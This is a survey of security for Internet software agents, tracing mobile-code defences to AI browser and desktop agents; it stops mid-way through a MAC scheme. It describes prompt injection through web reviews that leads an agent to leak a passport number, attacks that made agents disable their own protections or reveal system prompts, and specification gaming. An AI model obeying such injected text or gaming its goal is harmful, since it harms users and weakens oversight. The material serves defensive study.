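# Security risks of software agents on the Internet, from mobile code to AI agents

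## Internet agents and the four directions of attack

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal with some autonomy, using authority given to it by a person or organisation, called its principal (early papers write "initiator" or "sender"). On the Internet, an agent works across networks and computers that its principal does not control, and some of the parties it deals with may be hostile. The agent can damage the machines it uses, other people can steal from it or turn it against its principal, and the harm can also reach third parties who never agreed to deal with it. Researchers first worked through these risks in the 1990s, for programs that moved from one computer to another. Most of their questions have come up again with agents built on language models, though the attacker is often in a different position.

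### Terms and a running example

An agent's host is the computer and software on which it runs. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) call this the "agent platform" in *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some agents stay on one host, while a mobile agent suspends itself, moves to another host and resumes running there.

Systems differ in how much moves with the agent. A Java applet, a small program that a web browser downloads and runs, brings only its code. Aglets, a system from IBM Japan, also carried the values of the agent's variables, but not its exact place in the program. Sumatra, from the University of Maryland, carried running threads as well. Jansen and Karygiannis analyze only agents that carry both code and state, meaning whatever the program has stored and worked out so far.

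An AI agent is an agent in which a language model chooses the steps, by reading text and calling tools such as a browser or a payment service. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) officially describes it as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for discretionary actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight. Since the end of September 2026, US federal papers have used "SI agent" instead, where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name does not refer to a more capable class of agent.

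One errand serves as an example throughout. A traveller needs a seat from Boston to Lisbon on 12 March, will pay up to $600, and hands the job to an agent. A mobile agent travels to the computers of three airlines in turn, queries the fares on each, and returns to the cheapest to buy the seat. It carries its search code, the fares found so far, the $600 limit and a means of payment. An AI agent stays on the traveller's laptop or on a provider's server. It opens the three airlines' websites in a browser where the traveller is already logged in, reads the pages, clicks and types.

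### Basic security ideas

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Goldschlag, Landwehr and Reed (1996) illustrate the difference in *Agent Safety and Security*, a book chapter from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In their example, an airline's reservation system should disclose a traveller's bookings to that traveller's agent and no other. The airline cannot apply this authorization rule without first authenticating the agent. How much proof to require depends on the request. Jansen and Karygiannis would let an agent read published prices without identifying itself, but would require authentication before it buys. The buyer's agent will also need proof of the seller's identity.

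Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. For the flight agent, that might mean permission to make one payment of at most $600 to an airline, with no access to the traveller's email. The rule limits the damage from both attacks and mistakes. A host can enforce it by confining the program to a sandbox, a restricted space that Goldschlag and his co-authors called a "safe box".

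A digital signature lets a recipient check who approved a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it since. The traveller has a private key *S*, which stays secret, and a matching public key *P*, which anyone may have. To sign an agent package *M*, the traveller's computer computes a hash *H(M)*, a short string that changes unpredictably if *M* changes, and transforms it with the private key. In the RSA system, which the 1996 chapter uses for its examples, the signature is *s* = RSA(*S*, *H(M)*). The airline applies the public key to the signature and computes the hash of the package itself. If RSA(*P*, *s*) equals *H(M)*, the holder of *S* signed exactly this package.

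A valid signature does not show that the package is harmless. It also does not cover anything the agent picks up after departure, such as the fares from the first two airlines. The agent would have to carry the traveller's private key to sign those fares in the traveller's name, and any host along the way could copy the key. Goldschlag and colleagues saw a "fundamental unsolved problem" in how a principal can delegate authority to an agent without letting the machine that runs it abuse that authority.

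The attack surface of a system is every point where an attacker can feed it input or act on it. An airline that accepts mobile agents can be attacked through any program that arrives, and an AI agent can be attacked through any text it reads.

### The hazards of 1996

Goldschlag and his co-authors took seriously the objection that agents are only programs and need no security theory of their own. One of their two replies was that an infrastructure for agents encourages people to share programs as well as data, which greatly magnifies the threat from viruses and other malicious code. They defined a worm as an independent program that spreads within or between systems and may or may not be malicious, which made an agent indistinguishable from a worm. They observed that writing a program that could move between Internet sites took real skill in 1987, and they expected casual users to be able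 to do it by 1997. Most people rarely installed new software, but a browser that fetched and ran programs invisibly would expose them to the threat all the time.

They also replied that agents let people run programs on machines they could not normally reach, which makes those machines and the data on them more vulnerable. For example, no airline would give a passing customer an account on its reservation computer, but accepting the customer's agent comes close to doing so.

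They then divided the hazards by who needs protection. They listed three dangers to the world from an agent and its principal: impostor agents without proper authorization, authorized agents that misbehave, and accidents. This category includes a faulty flight agent that endlessly repeats the same fare query and one that fetches other passengers' records.

The outside world can also harm the agent and its principal. A hostile party may corrupt the agent so that it keeps running but no longer does what the traveller intended. The attacker may also steal the credit card number the agent carries, or replay a valid action so that a traveller who wanted one seat pays for two.

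The remaining category covers dangers to a user from imported code, which in 1996 meant applets. Suppose the traveller downloads a fare-comparison applet and it sends the contents of a private address book to a stranger. The protective techniques are the same as for a visiting mobile agent, but Goldschlag and his co-authors judged this problem harder. An airline can limit a visiting agent to minimal permissions, but the traveller expects an applet to run with the traveller's own permissions, like any other program on the machine, until it starts to abuse them. They wrote that detecting when this happens is "in general, impossible". Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An applet may legitimately open a network connection and read private data, but it should not send that data over the connection.

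An AI agent in the traveller's browser is closest to this last case because it also acts with the user's permissions. The important difference is that its code may contain nothing malicious.

### NIST's four directions

Three years later, Jansen and Karygiannis sorted the threats by attacker and target. Their model has only two components, the agent and the host, and covers four directions of attack.

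An agent can attack the host it visits. It may claim another agent's identity, read data it has no right to, or use so much computing power that the host can't serve anyone else. A mobile agent might arrive at an airline's host under the name of a large corporate customer to obtain that customer's private fares. This direction is worse than ordinary hacking because the host has agreed in advance to run code that outsiders wrote and nobody on its side has reviewed.

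One agent can attack another on the same host. A program on the airline's computer might pose as a well-known ticket agency and ask the traveller's agent for a card number. Jansen and Karygiannis also include floods of messages, which cost the victim money if it pays for processor time, and repudiation, where an agent takes part in a sale and later denies that it happened.

A host can attack the agent it is running, and the literature calls such a machine a malicious host. The third airline's computer can read the two fares already collected, and the $600 limit, and quote accordingly. It can see every instruction the agent executes, and it can change the agent's data, delay it or shut it down. Encrypting messages does not fully prevent eavesdropping. In one of the report's examples, a host detects only that someone's agent is communicating with a travel agent. That is enough to infer that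 the person will soon be away, and the host's administrators tell burglars. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) had already argued that mobile agents are harder to secure mainly because they pass through hosts that their principals trust to different degrees, and their state can change for the worse on the way.

Finally, outsiders can attack the host and its communications. For example, someone who intercepts the agent's purchase order on the network can resend it four times, so that the traveller buys five seats. This category is partly a catch-all, in which Jansen and Karygiannis include attacks between agents on different hosts, attacks by one host on another, and conventional break-ins through the operating system.

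Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998) divided the problem differently in *D'Agents*, which describes a mobile-agent system built at Dartmouth College. They distinguished between protecting a single machine, a group of machines, and the agent. The NIST scheme has no separate direction for the group, although an agent's demands can be acceptable on each host it visits but excessive in total.

NIST withdrew the 1999 report on 1 August 2018, together with ten other old publications. It said that present environments and technologies had become "significantly more complex" than those the report covered, and that it would not revise or replace the report. The report is therefore no longer current guidance, but NIST did not identify any mistake in the four directions, and they remain a useful check on newer threat models.

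### From travelling code to travelling text

An AI agent's code usually stays where somebody installed it, but text written by strangers reaches it over the network. The underlying language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the agent cannot reliably tell a legitimate command from a malicious instruction embedded in the page. Exploiting this weakness is called indirect prompt injection, and it does not require sending a program across the network. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes instructions placed as plain text in user comments, which browser defences against injected scripts do not block because the comments contain no script.

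Suppose someone posts a review on an airline's website instructing booking assistants to confirm passport details at another web address before paying. If the model follows the instruction, the traveller's agent goes to that address and enters the passport number. In 1999 terminology, this is both alteration and disclosure. With one sentence, the reviewer gets the same result that a hostile host could get by rewriting the agent's code or reading its memory.

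The page can do only part of what a hostile host could. It cannot read the agent's internal steps, copy the agent or halt it, and it gets the $600 limit only if the agent types the figure somewhere. It can waste the agent's time, for example with a decoy that draws the agent away from the part of the page it needs. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) acknowledges this attack but does not solve it.

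But far more people can now attack. In 1999 the attacker had to run or subvert a computer on the agent's route. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to secure agents that operate a browser, lists easier ways to attack: running a website, posting a review on someone else's site, or buying an advertisement that appears inside a trusted page.

The same study assumes that the user, the browser, the model's provider and the "harness" (the software that shows pages to the model and carries out its actions) are all trustworthy, which excludes the malicious host. This is reasonable for an agent on the traveller's own laptop. If the agent runs on a rented server, though, the assumption means trusting the company that runs the server, a kind of trust that the mobile-agent researchers declined to assume.

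Researchers disagree on how far to trust the website. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) treats the site's owner as honest and only the content that other people add as suspect. It argues that any guarantee must rely on some party, and that visiting an outright malicious site is unsafe whatever the defence. Zverev and colleagues allow for hostile owners, but they assume the user keeps a list of trusted sites and has accounts only on those. The difference would matter to the traveller if a search led the agent to an unfamiliar discount ticket shop.

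Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which restricts what code from one origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port) can do with the resources of another. The policy was made for scripts inside a page, whereas an agent reads one site and types into the next as a person would, using that person's logged-in accounts. Extending the policy to agents would hinder ordinary errands, such as copying a flight time from an airline's site into an online calendar. It would also miss leaks within a single origin, such as when an agent posts the traveller's booking reference in a public review on the airline's own pages.

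Zverev and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on 28 linked websites built for the test. Of 56 ordinary tasks, 22 required data to move between origins. The defence asked the user to approve such movements, but between 53.2 and 73.2 per cent of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. These rates do not estimate how often real attacks work, because the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever untrusted text reached it, and included same-site attacks, which the defence does not cover. The results do show that separating sites is not enough if an attacker controls the model's output.

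Both of the 1996 reasons for treating agents separately now need amending. Sharing text is now enough to create the danger that came from sharing programs in 1996. The reason concerning access changes because the traveller's AI agent enters the traveller's own accounts rather than a computer that was closed to the traveller, so the question is who else can steer the agent there.

### Where the old map fits badly

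The table sets each of NIST's directions beside its nearest equivalent for an AI agent that books the flight through a browser.

| Direction in 1999 | Nearest case for a browsing agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on host | The agent deletes files on the traveller's laptop, or cancels another booking in the airline account | Partial: "host" could mean the laptop or the website |
| Agent on agent | An airline's sales agent sends the traveller's agent false fares or hidden instructions | Good |
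| Host on agent | A page on a fraudulent ticket site directs the agent to pay the wrong party | Partial: the page can steer the agent but not read its memory or stop it |
| Outsider on host | A stranger's review on an honest airline's site redirects the agent | Poor: the target is the agent, and the site keeps working normally |

Of the four directions of attack, attacks between agents have changed the least. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems of several language-model agents, organises the field around work that passes from one principal to another, as it does between the traveller's agent and the airline's.

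Much of the trouble elsewhere comes from the word "host", because the work a host did in 1999 is now divided. The airline's computer then both ran the agent and supplied it with fares. Now the laptop or the provider's server runs the agent, and the website supplies what it reads. The airline may serve a page, but other people write the reviews on it. NIST's scheme has no direction of attack from an outsider to an agent through an honest host, which is the path of the passport attack above.

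The scheme also assumes an attacker, or at least a defect. In January 2026, NIST listed new risks it saw in AI agents. Besides manipulated inputs and planted backdoors, the list included uncompromised models that still cause harm, for instance through "specification gaming", where a system meets the letter of its goal by unintended means. If the flight agent finds no seat under $600, it might open a second account in the traveller's name to collect a new-customer discount. The closest the older papers come to this is accidental errors and programming mistakes, which a programmer can find in the code and correct. The flight agent's software works as built, but it pursues its goal in a way that nobody approved.

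On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave such events a name in a set of voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the system is the source rather than the target. Actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed by the attacker, so they do not by themselves make a control incident. An unwanted second account would therefore count as a control incident if the agent arrived at the idea unaided, but not if a stranger's text prompted it. Someone has to reconstruct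 the cause before the event can be classified.

Masquerade has changed its meaning too. Jansen and Karygiannis used the term for an attack in which an agent falsely claimed an identity. Today people give their own passwords to their agents, so an agent can log in to an airline's website as the traveller. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that businesses may struggle to distinguish a customer's agent from the customer, and that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability. A follow-up on 27 October proposed that every agent should have an identity distinct from its principal's and traceable to whoever launched it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of its proposals.

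## Protecting a computer from the agents it runs

An airline that accepts visiting agents lets strangers' programs run on the computer that holds its bookings. Operating systems had long faced a similar problem, because several people's programs share one machine, and the designers of agent systems borrowed their main idea from operating systems. Jansen and Karygiannis describe it as a reference monitor, a piece of software that every access to data or equipment must go through. It has to be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and small enough to analyse and test. Some techniques for mobile agents build such a monitor around the program, while others give the computer something to check before the program starts.

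### Safe interpreters

An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. The host receives the agent as source text or as bytecode, a compact intermediate form. The interpreter can examine each command before executing it, and can refuse a harmful command or replace it with a safe version. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, one command it might refuse is the one that executes an arbitrary string of data as a program. An agent with that command could assemble and run new instructions after the host had checked the old ones.

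Safe-Tcl, a restricted version of the Tcl scripting language, places the agent in a "padded cell", where a safe interpreter screens its commands before the main interpreter can execute them. A host can run several safe interpreters with different policies, perhaps one for agents from known travel agencies and a stricter one for all others. Before a Java program runs, a verifier checks its bytecode for violations of the language's type rules. A component called the Security Manager then allows or denies each request for a file or a network connection.

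If the interpreter has no gaps, the agent can do only what the host's policy permits, but the policy may not cover everything that matters. Java in the 1990s could not track how much memory, processor time and network capacity each running thread used, so an agent could obey every access rule and still slow the airline's computer for everyone else.

### Software-based fault isolation

Interpretation slows programs down. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes how to run untrusted code directly on the processor, after altering the code so that it cannot write or jump outside its own part of memory. The method was meant for extensions to databases and desktop publishing programs. *Omniware* (Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe) applies it to mobile code for the Web.

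The host divides memory into segments. All addresses in a segment begin with the same bits, called the segment identifier. An untrusted module gets one segment for its code and another for its data, so it cannot rewrite its own instructions. Some instructions contain a fixed address, which the host can check in advance. Others take their address from a register, a small store inside the processor whose contents are unknown until the program runs. Before each such write or jump, the compiler inserts one instruction to clear the identifier bits of the address and another to fill in the module's own identifier.

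Suppose that addresses have 32 bits and that the agent's data segment has the identifier 0x3A (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number). The remaining 24 bits give the offset, which is the position within the segment. The agent tries to write to 0x51001234, which belongs to another program:

- 0x51001234 AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x00001234
- 0x00001234 OR 0x3A000000 = 0x3A001234

The write lands at the same offset in the agent's own segment. An address that already began with 0x3A would be unchanged. The host receives no alert, and the agent may have damaged its own data, but the other program is safe. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a slower version for programmers who want to find the fault. It inserts four instructions that compare the identifiers and stop the program if they differ.

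A hostile agent might try to jump past the inserted masking instructions, straight to the write. To make such a jump harmless, the method reserves certain registers for the inserted code, and every risky write takes its address from one of them. If the agent skips the masking, the register still holds a valid address. When the host loads the module, a verifier rejects any code that breaks these rules, so the host does not have to trust whoever compiled it.

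An agent could damage more than memory, for example by requesting that the operating system delete a file. The method converts such requests into calls to trusted code, which allows or refuses them.

On the two types of computer that Wahbe and colleagues tested, programs took on average 4.3 per cent longer to run. By default, the method checks writes and jumps but not reads, so the flight agent could not change another customer's booking elsewhere in the same memory, but it could read it. Confining reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8 per cent on one machine and 17.6 per cent on the other. Both machines had RISC processors, which have registers to spare. McCamant and Morrisett later studied the approach on the other main family of processors, CISC, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*.

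### Signatures, state appraisal and path histories

With signed code, the host receives the program, a signature and a certificate that links the signer's public key to a name. A valid signature proves who signed the program and that it has not changed since. Its meaning depends on whether the signer is the programmer, the user or an independent reviewer. Jansen and Karygiannis pointed out that programmers' signatures began as a digital form of shrink wrap, with the usual warranty disclaimers still in force. Many users had nevertheless come to trust software because it had a valid signature, and Jansen and Karygiannis thought this could end in disaster. They preferred a reviewer's signature but conceded that good security reviews are hard to get in reasonable time.

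State appraisal also checks data collected after the traveller signs the agent. The agent's author and its owner each write a function that examines the agent's data, and they sign these functions along with the code. The airline runs the functions when the agent arrives. The traveller's function might check that the spending limit is still $600 and that the number of fares matches the number of airlines visited. If the data break a condition that must always hold, the agent gets no privileges. If they break a less critical one, the agent might be allowed to read fares but not to buy.

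The technique can detect only the changes that somebody foresaw. If the first airline recorded a rival's $450 fare as $650, the false figure would look like any other fare. Jansen and Karygiannis report that the technique's developers doubted whether a host could always tell normal results from deceptive ones.

A path history shows a host where an agent has been. Each host adds an entry that names itself and the next host, and signs it together with the previous entry. If host *i* has the private key *Sᵢ* and the previous entry is *eᵢ₋₁*, the new signature is RSA(*Sᵢ*, *H*(*IDᵢ*, *IDᵢ₊₁*, *eᵢ₋₁*)). Because each signature depends on the previous entry, nobody can alter an entry in the middle of the chain without detection. The third airline can check the chain and refuse an agent that has passed through a host it distrusts, or limit what that agent may use. The chain does not show what the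 earlier hosts did to the agent, but the signed entries stop a host from denying that it handled the agent, which may discourage abuse. Checking the chain takes longer with every stop.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the producer of the code the work of showing that it is safe:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure for turning a program into a logical statement, the axioms that a proof may use, and the conditions that the host promises will hold when the program starts.
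2. The producer applies the procedure to its machine code. The resulting statement, the safety predicate, says that no instruction will violate the policy.
3. The producer proves the predicate and sends the proof with the code.
4. The host checks that the proof is valid and that it matches the code it received.
5. If both checks succeed, the host runs the code at full speed with no further tests.

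One of their examples is a table inside an operating system. Each entry has a tag and a data word, and a user's program may change the data word in its own entry only if the tag is not zero. The host guarantees that it will supply the address of the right entry and that the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero.

The procedure works backwards from the program's last instruction. At the write, it adds the requirement that the address be writable. At the test that skips the write if the tag is zero, it weakens the requirement to "if the tag is not zero, the address is writable". The host guarantees this condition, so the proof succeeds. The proof would fail for a program without the test.

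The host does not need a signature or need to know who wrote the code. Altering the code changes the predicate, so the old proof will normally no longer be valid. If it is still valid, the altered code also satisfies the policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short programs that select which network messages to pass on. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than versions protected by fault isolation or by a safe programming language. Their tools generated all the proofs automatically, but these filters contained no loops, and no tool can do the same for every program. Necula and Lee considered this one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Jansen and Karygiannis added that proofs could grow very large and that the method ties the code to one kind of hardware.

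A proof also covers only what the policy states. The policies that Necula and Lee tested were mainly about memory, so a flight-booking agent could satisfy one and still buy a ticket for the wrong day.

### What the early systems offered

Goldschlag and colleagues compared four environments that existed in 1996: Safe-Tcl, Java, Microsoft's plug-ins for Visual Basic and OLE, and Telescript, General Magic's language for mobile agents.

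| Feature | Safe-Tcl | Java | VB/OLE | Telescript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic checksums | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resource limits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Auditing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accounting | No | No | No | Yes |
| Checks before running | No | Yes | No | No |
| Checks while running | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Type restrictions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
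| Interpreter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection against replay | No | No | No | No |

A signature alone does little to protect a computer. The signature on a Microsoft plug-in let users find out who had made it, but the plug-in ran as native machine code with full access to the operating system and every open application. Telescript had the most complete set of features. It let the programmer, the host and the network's administrators each restrict an agent's credentials. None of the four systems stopped someone from replaying an agent to repeat a purchase.

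Goldschlag and his co-authors compared the features that the designers provided, but did not attack the systems to test those features. *Evaluating the Security Of Three Java-Based Mobile Agent Systems* (Fischmeister, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2001) reports such attacks on IBM's Aglets, the commercial system Jumping Beans, and Grasshopper, from the research institute GMD FOKUS. The researchers installed the three systems on a test network at the University of California, Santa Barbara. All three used Java's Security Manager to enforce their rules.

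For each system, the researchers made an access matrix, a grid with the system's components as both rows and columns. Each cell records whether one component can reach another directly, indirectly or not at all. The researchers worked out which operations the policy should allow for every possible access, then tried the operations and compared the results with the policy.

In Aglets, an agent could cause an error on purpose and read the error record, which named parts of the host's internal code. By following those names, it reached the database of security rules, where it could change any rule because the Security Manager did not check such changes. Aglets was also supposed to put a warning banner on every window that an untrusted agent opened. A bug disabled the banner, which let the researchers' agent display a fake login prompt and mail them the password.

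An agent in Jumping Beans could shut down the whole system with one ordinary Java command that the Security Manager failed to block. It could also exploit a safety rule that let an agent's privileges shrink but never grow. If an agent gave up all access to itself, not even the controller in charge of the network could remove it. An administrator had to delete the stored data by hand and restart the system.

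Grasshopper's agents could access the queue of keyboard and mouse events. The researchers' agent sent the key combination for quitting, waited for the confirmation dialogue box, and then sent a return keypress. Another attack replaced the active security policy by creating a new one.

Most of these attacks succeeded because some route to a protected resource bypassed the check, which is the first thing a reference monitor has to prevent. The tests used early versions of the three products, all of which had newer releases by the time the paper appeared. The researchers considered only attacks by agents on the authorization rules.

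### Harmful combinations and approval fatigue

A monitor without such gaps would still check actions one at a time, so it could allow actions that are harmful only in combination. Under the 1996 rules for Java applets, an applet could read a file only if the user agreed in a pop-up window, and could open network connections only to the machine it came from. An applet could obey both rules and still send the file to that machine, where a dishonest author could collect it. To prevent this, the host would need to record what the applet has read and consult that record before allowing a connection.

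Asking the user about each doubtful step does not fully solve the problem. Goldschlag and his co-authors considered a rule that the user must approve every file access, and predicted that people would "mindlessly validate" most of the requests or give up on the applet. This is now usually called approval fatigue. They had no experiment to support the prediction. Even a careful user would have difficulty judging the requests, because a pop-up requesting access to one file does not show where its contents will go afterwards.

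### The same defences around AI agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tested how much of this protection exists in AI agents that run on a user's own computer. These agents can run system commands and can have access to files, email and other accounts. Users extend them with "skills", packages of instructions that may also contain programs. The study compares the language model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the tools to system calls, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel. A model can be deceived, as a person can by a phishing email, so the protection has to work whatever the model does.

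Skills make advance checks less useful. A skill's instructions are text, and the model chooses which tools to call when it reads them, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it is used. A signature could still identify the publisher, but except in any programs that come with the skill, there is no fixed sequence of actions for a reviewer to approve or a producer to prove safe. Protection therefore depends mostly on controls that operate while the agent runs.

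The researchers chose four popular open-source systems with different designs. OpenClaw has many functions and does not use a sandbox by default. IronClaw, a version written to prioritize security, runs tools in a restricted environment and limits which web addresses they can contact. Nanobot's central program is under 6,000 lines long. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs a complete OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox.

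Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what the agent did to files and the network, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's account. They tried 16 attacks, five through a malicious skill and eleven through messages from someone the agent already accepted as a contact. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the results show which attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

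In the table, "n/a" gives the number of attacks that did not apply because the system lacked the relevant feature.

| What the attacks tried to do | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or downloaded commands | 2 | 2 | 0 (1 n/a) | 2 | 2 |
| Reach data of other users or skills, or the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 3 (2 n/a) | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
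| Send unapproved messages or web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tamper with logs or evade audits | 2 | 2 | 1 (1 n/a) | 0 (1 n/a) | 2 |
| All attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 (4 n/a) | 7 (1 n/a) | 11 |

IronClaw and Nanobot both have a count of seven, but only 12 attacks applied to IronClaw, compared with 15 for Nanobot. IronClaw's count is low partly because it has fewer features to attack.

Sandboxing made the clearest difference to attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets. All five of these attacks worked on OpenClaw, while 13 of the 15 attempts on the three other systems failed. None of the three let an attacker rewrite the agent's program, read secrets from its environment or take credentials from the user's home folder. In the two attempts that succeeded, IronClaw changed its own configuration to switch off protections, and NemoClaw revealed its system prompt, the standing instructions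 given to the model. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes. Nanobot blocked all five attacks, but this result does not apply to a default installation. Its sandbox is off by default, and the researchers turned it on, as its documentation recommends.

NemoClaw is the clearest example of what a sandbox leaves exposed. Its sandbox protects the computer, but all five attacks on the agent's memory and on the data of other users and skills succeeded inside it. An operating system would give each program its own memory, but in every system the study examined, the tools share the model's working text, so the output of one tool can influence the next.

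Two attacks worked on all four systems. In the first, a user asked for a secret that another user had told the agent, and the agent revealed it. In the second, the agent sent an unsolicited message to an outside account. The attacks used the agent's past conversations and its messaging channel, both of which it needs for its job. The first attack requires an agent that several people share, as in a family or an office.

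The main tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122b. Pirch and colleagues then repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models and concluded that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this, since six of the seven successful attacks also worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The support from OpenClaw is weaker, because the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5, fewer than on IronClaw with the same model. To save money, the researchers did not adapt the failed OpenClaw attacks to the new models, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Even so, a more cautious model appears to have stopped many simple attacks on a system with few other defences.

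### When the task requires the dangerous access

To book a seat, the flight agent needs the traveller's passport number, a means of payment and a connection to the airline. A sandbox can hide the rest of the laptop and block every website except those of the three airlines, but it can't check whether the agent is buying the right ticket. If the agent spends $600 on a seat for 19 March instead of 12 March, it has used only the access it was supposed to have.

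The host can reduce the damage by granting narrower operations. Instead of giving the agent a card number, it could provide a tool that makes one payment of up to $600 to one of three named airlines. Pirch and colleagues recommend such interfaces for credentials, network access, file changes and system commands. The runtime should check the details of each request outside the model and prevent skills from replacing trusted tools with their own. For the Lisbon trip, the payment tool could also check the route and the date. But each added check requires more of the errand to be specified in advance, and some errands can't be fully specified. A traveller who asks for "somewhere warm in March" can't tell the host beforehand which bookings would be wrong.

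Harmful combinations need a different control because the host has to track where information came from. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool only the data it needs and labelling text by its source. The runtime could then use the labels to prevent a passport number, for instance, from being sent anywhere except the airline's booking form. They found no deliberate isolation of this kind in the four systems and did not build it themselves. It would be difficult to get right because a model can rephrase what it has read, and the label may not carry over to the new wording. If the host treated everything the model wrote after reading the passport number as private, it would also block the booking.

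Some decisions will still go to the user. Pirch and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue, and advise making permission requests specific, understandable and tied to behaviour the user can observe. A single request showing the airline, route, date and price gives the traveller something to check, unlike a prompt for every page the agent opens. The study did not test how carefully people read such requests.

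## Protecting an agent from the computer that runs it

A dishonest host can attack a visiting agent using the same control that lets a host confine it. Farmer and colleagues illustrated this malicious host problem in 1996 with an agent that compares air fares.

### The airline example

In one example, a travel agency programs the agent and a customer sends it to United Airlines' server, where it searches the flight database. It then does the same at American Airlines, compares the results and reserves seats. Each airline has a reason to give true information about its own flights, since it wants the customer's business. But the airlines compete, and the agent carries United's fares to American's server.

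American's server could raise the stored United fares before the agent compares them. Or it could move the agent's program counter, which records the next instruction to execute, to the branch that chooses American. Farmer and his co-authors concluded that an agent should make critical decisions only on a neutral host. The agent would take the fares to the customer's or the travel agency's computer, decide there, and then travel to the chosen airline.

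If American has the cheaper fare, United's server can also cheat by changing the number of seats the agent will request from 2 to 100. The agent then reserves 100 seats at American, whose flight appears to be full, and later customers have to fly with United. Because the number of seats should stay the same throughout the agent's trip, the customer can sign it together with the code, and American's server can then detect the change. The signature does not cover the fares, which the agent collects later.

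Altering an agent's data can also make it work against its sender, even if its code is unchanged. Farmer and his co-authors describe a security agent that visits a suspect computer, collects a list of the programs running there and takes it back to a trusted server. The agent stores the addresses of both machines. If the suspect computer swaps the two addresses and resets the program counter, the agent will collect the list from the trusted server and deliver it to the attacker.

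### What seemed impossible in 1996

Farmer and his co-authors sorted the goals of mobile-agent security by difficulty. Existing techniques could identify an agent's author and sender, detect changes to its code, encrypt the agent as it moved between cooperating hosts, and let a host decide what the agent may use. Other goals needed new work: languages in which every program is safe, privileges that vary with the agent's state, checks for a corrupted state, and a way for the sender to control which hosts may act for the agent.

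Most of these goals protect the host. The goals that protect the agent were mainly on a list of things that appeared impossible on untrusted hosts:

- verifying that nobody has tampered with the host's interpreter
- ensuring that the interpreter runs the agent correctly
- ensuring that the host runs the agent to the end
- ensuring that the host sends the agent to the right destination
- keeping private the agent's code and any data it needs on the way
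- letting the agent carry a usable key or other secret
- keeping messages between agents private
- telling an agent from its clone

A host can copy any key the agent uses, because it has to read the agent's instructions to execute them. Encrypting the key does not help, because the host then needs a second key to decrypt it. If the customer trusts the host with the second key, the host could instead communicate securely on the agent's behalf, and the agent would not need to carry a key. For this reason, Farmer and his co-authors expected the airline agent only to reserve seats. The customer would pay separately, from a computer that held the private key.

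Later researchers got around some of these limits, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee. *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, 2003) compares these protections to network encryption, which makes intercepted messages useless but doesn't prevent interception. A host can still attack a protected agent, but the protections aim to make the attack pointless or detectable.

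### Detecting changes to the fares

Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, accepted that an agent could not keep cryptographic keys secret from a malicious server. He thought that the integrity of the agent's computation was perhaps more critical than its privacy. His partial result authentication codes therefore use a new key at every stop and destroy the old one. For the agent that visits three airlines, the method works as follows:

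1. The traveller chooses a random secret key *k₁*, keeps a copy and gives it to the agent.
2. At the first airline, the agent computes a tag *t₁* = MAC(*k₁*, *fare₁*). MAC stands for message authentication code, a short checksum that only someone with the key can produce.
3. Before leaving, the agent computes the next key, *k₂* = *H*(*k₁*), and erases *k₁*.
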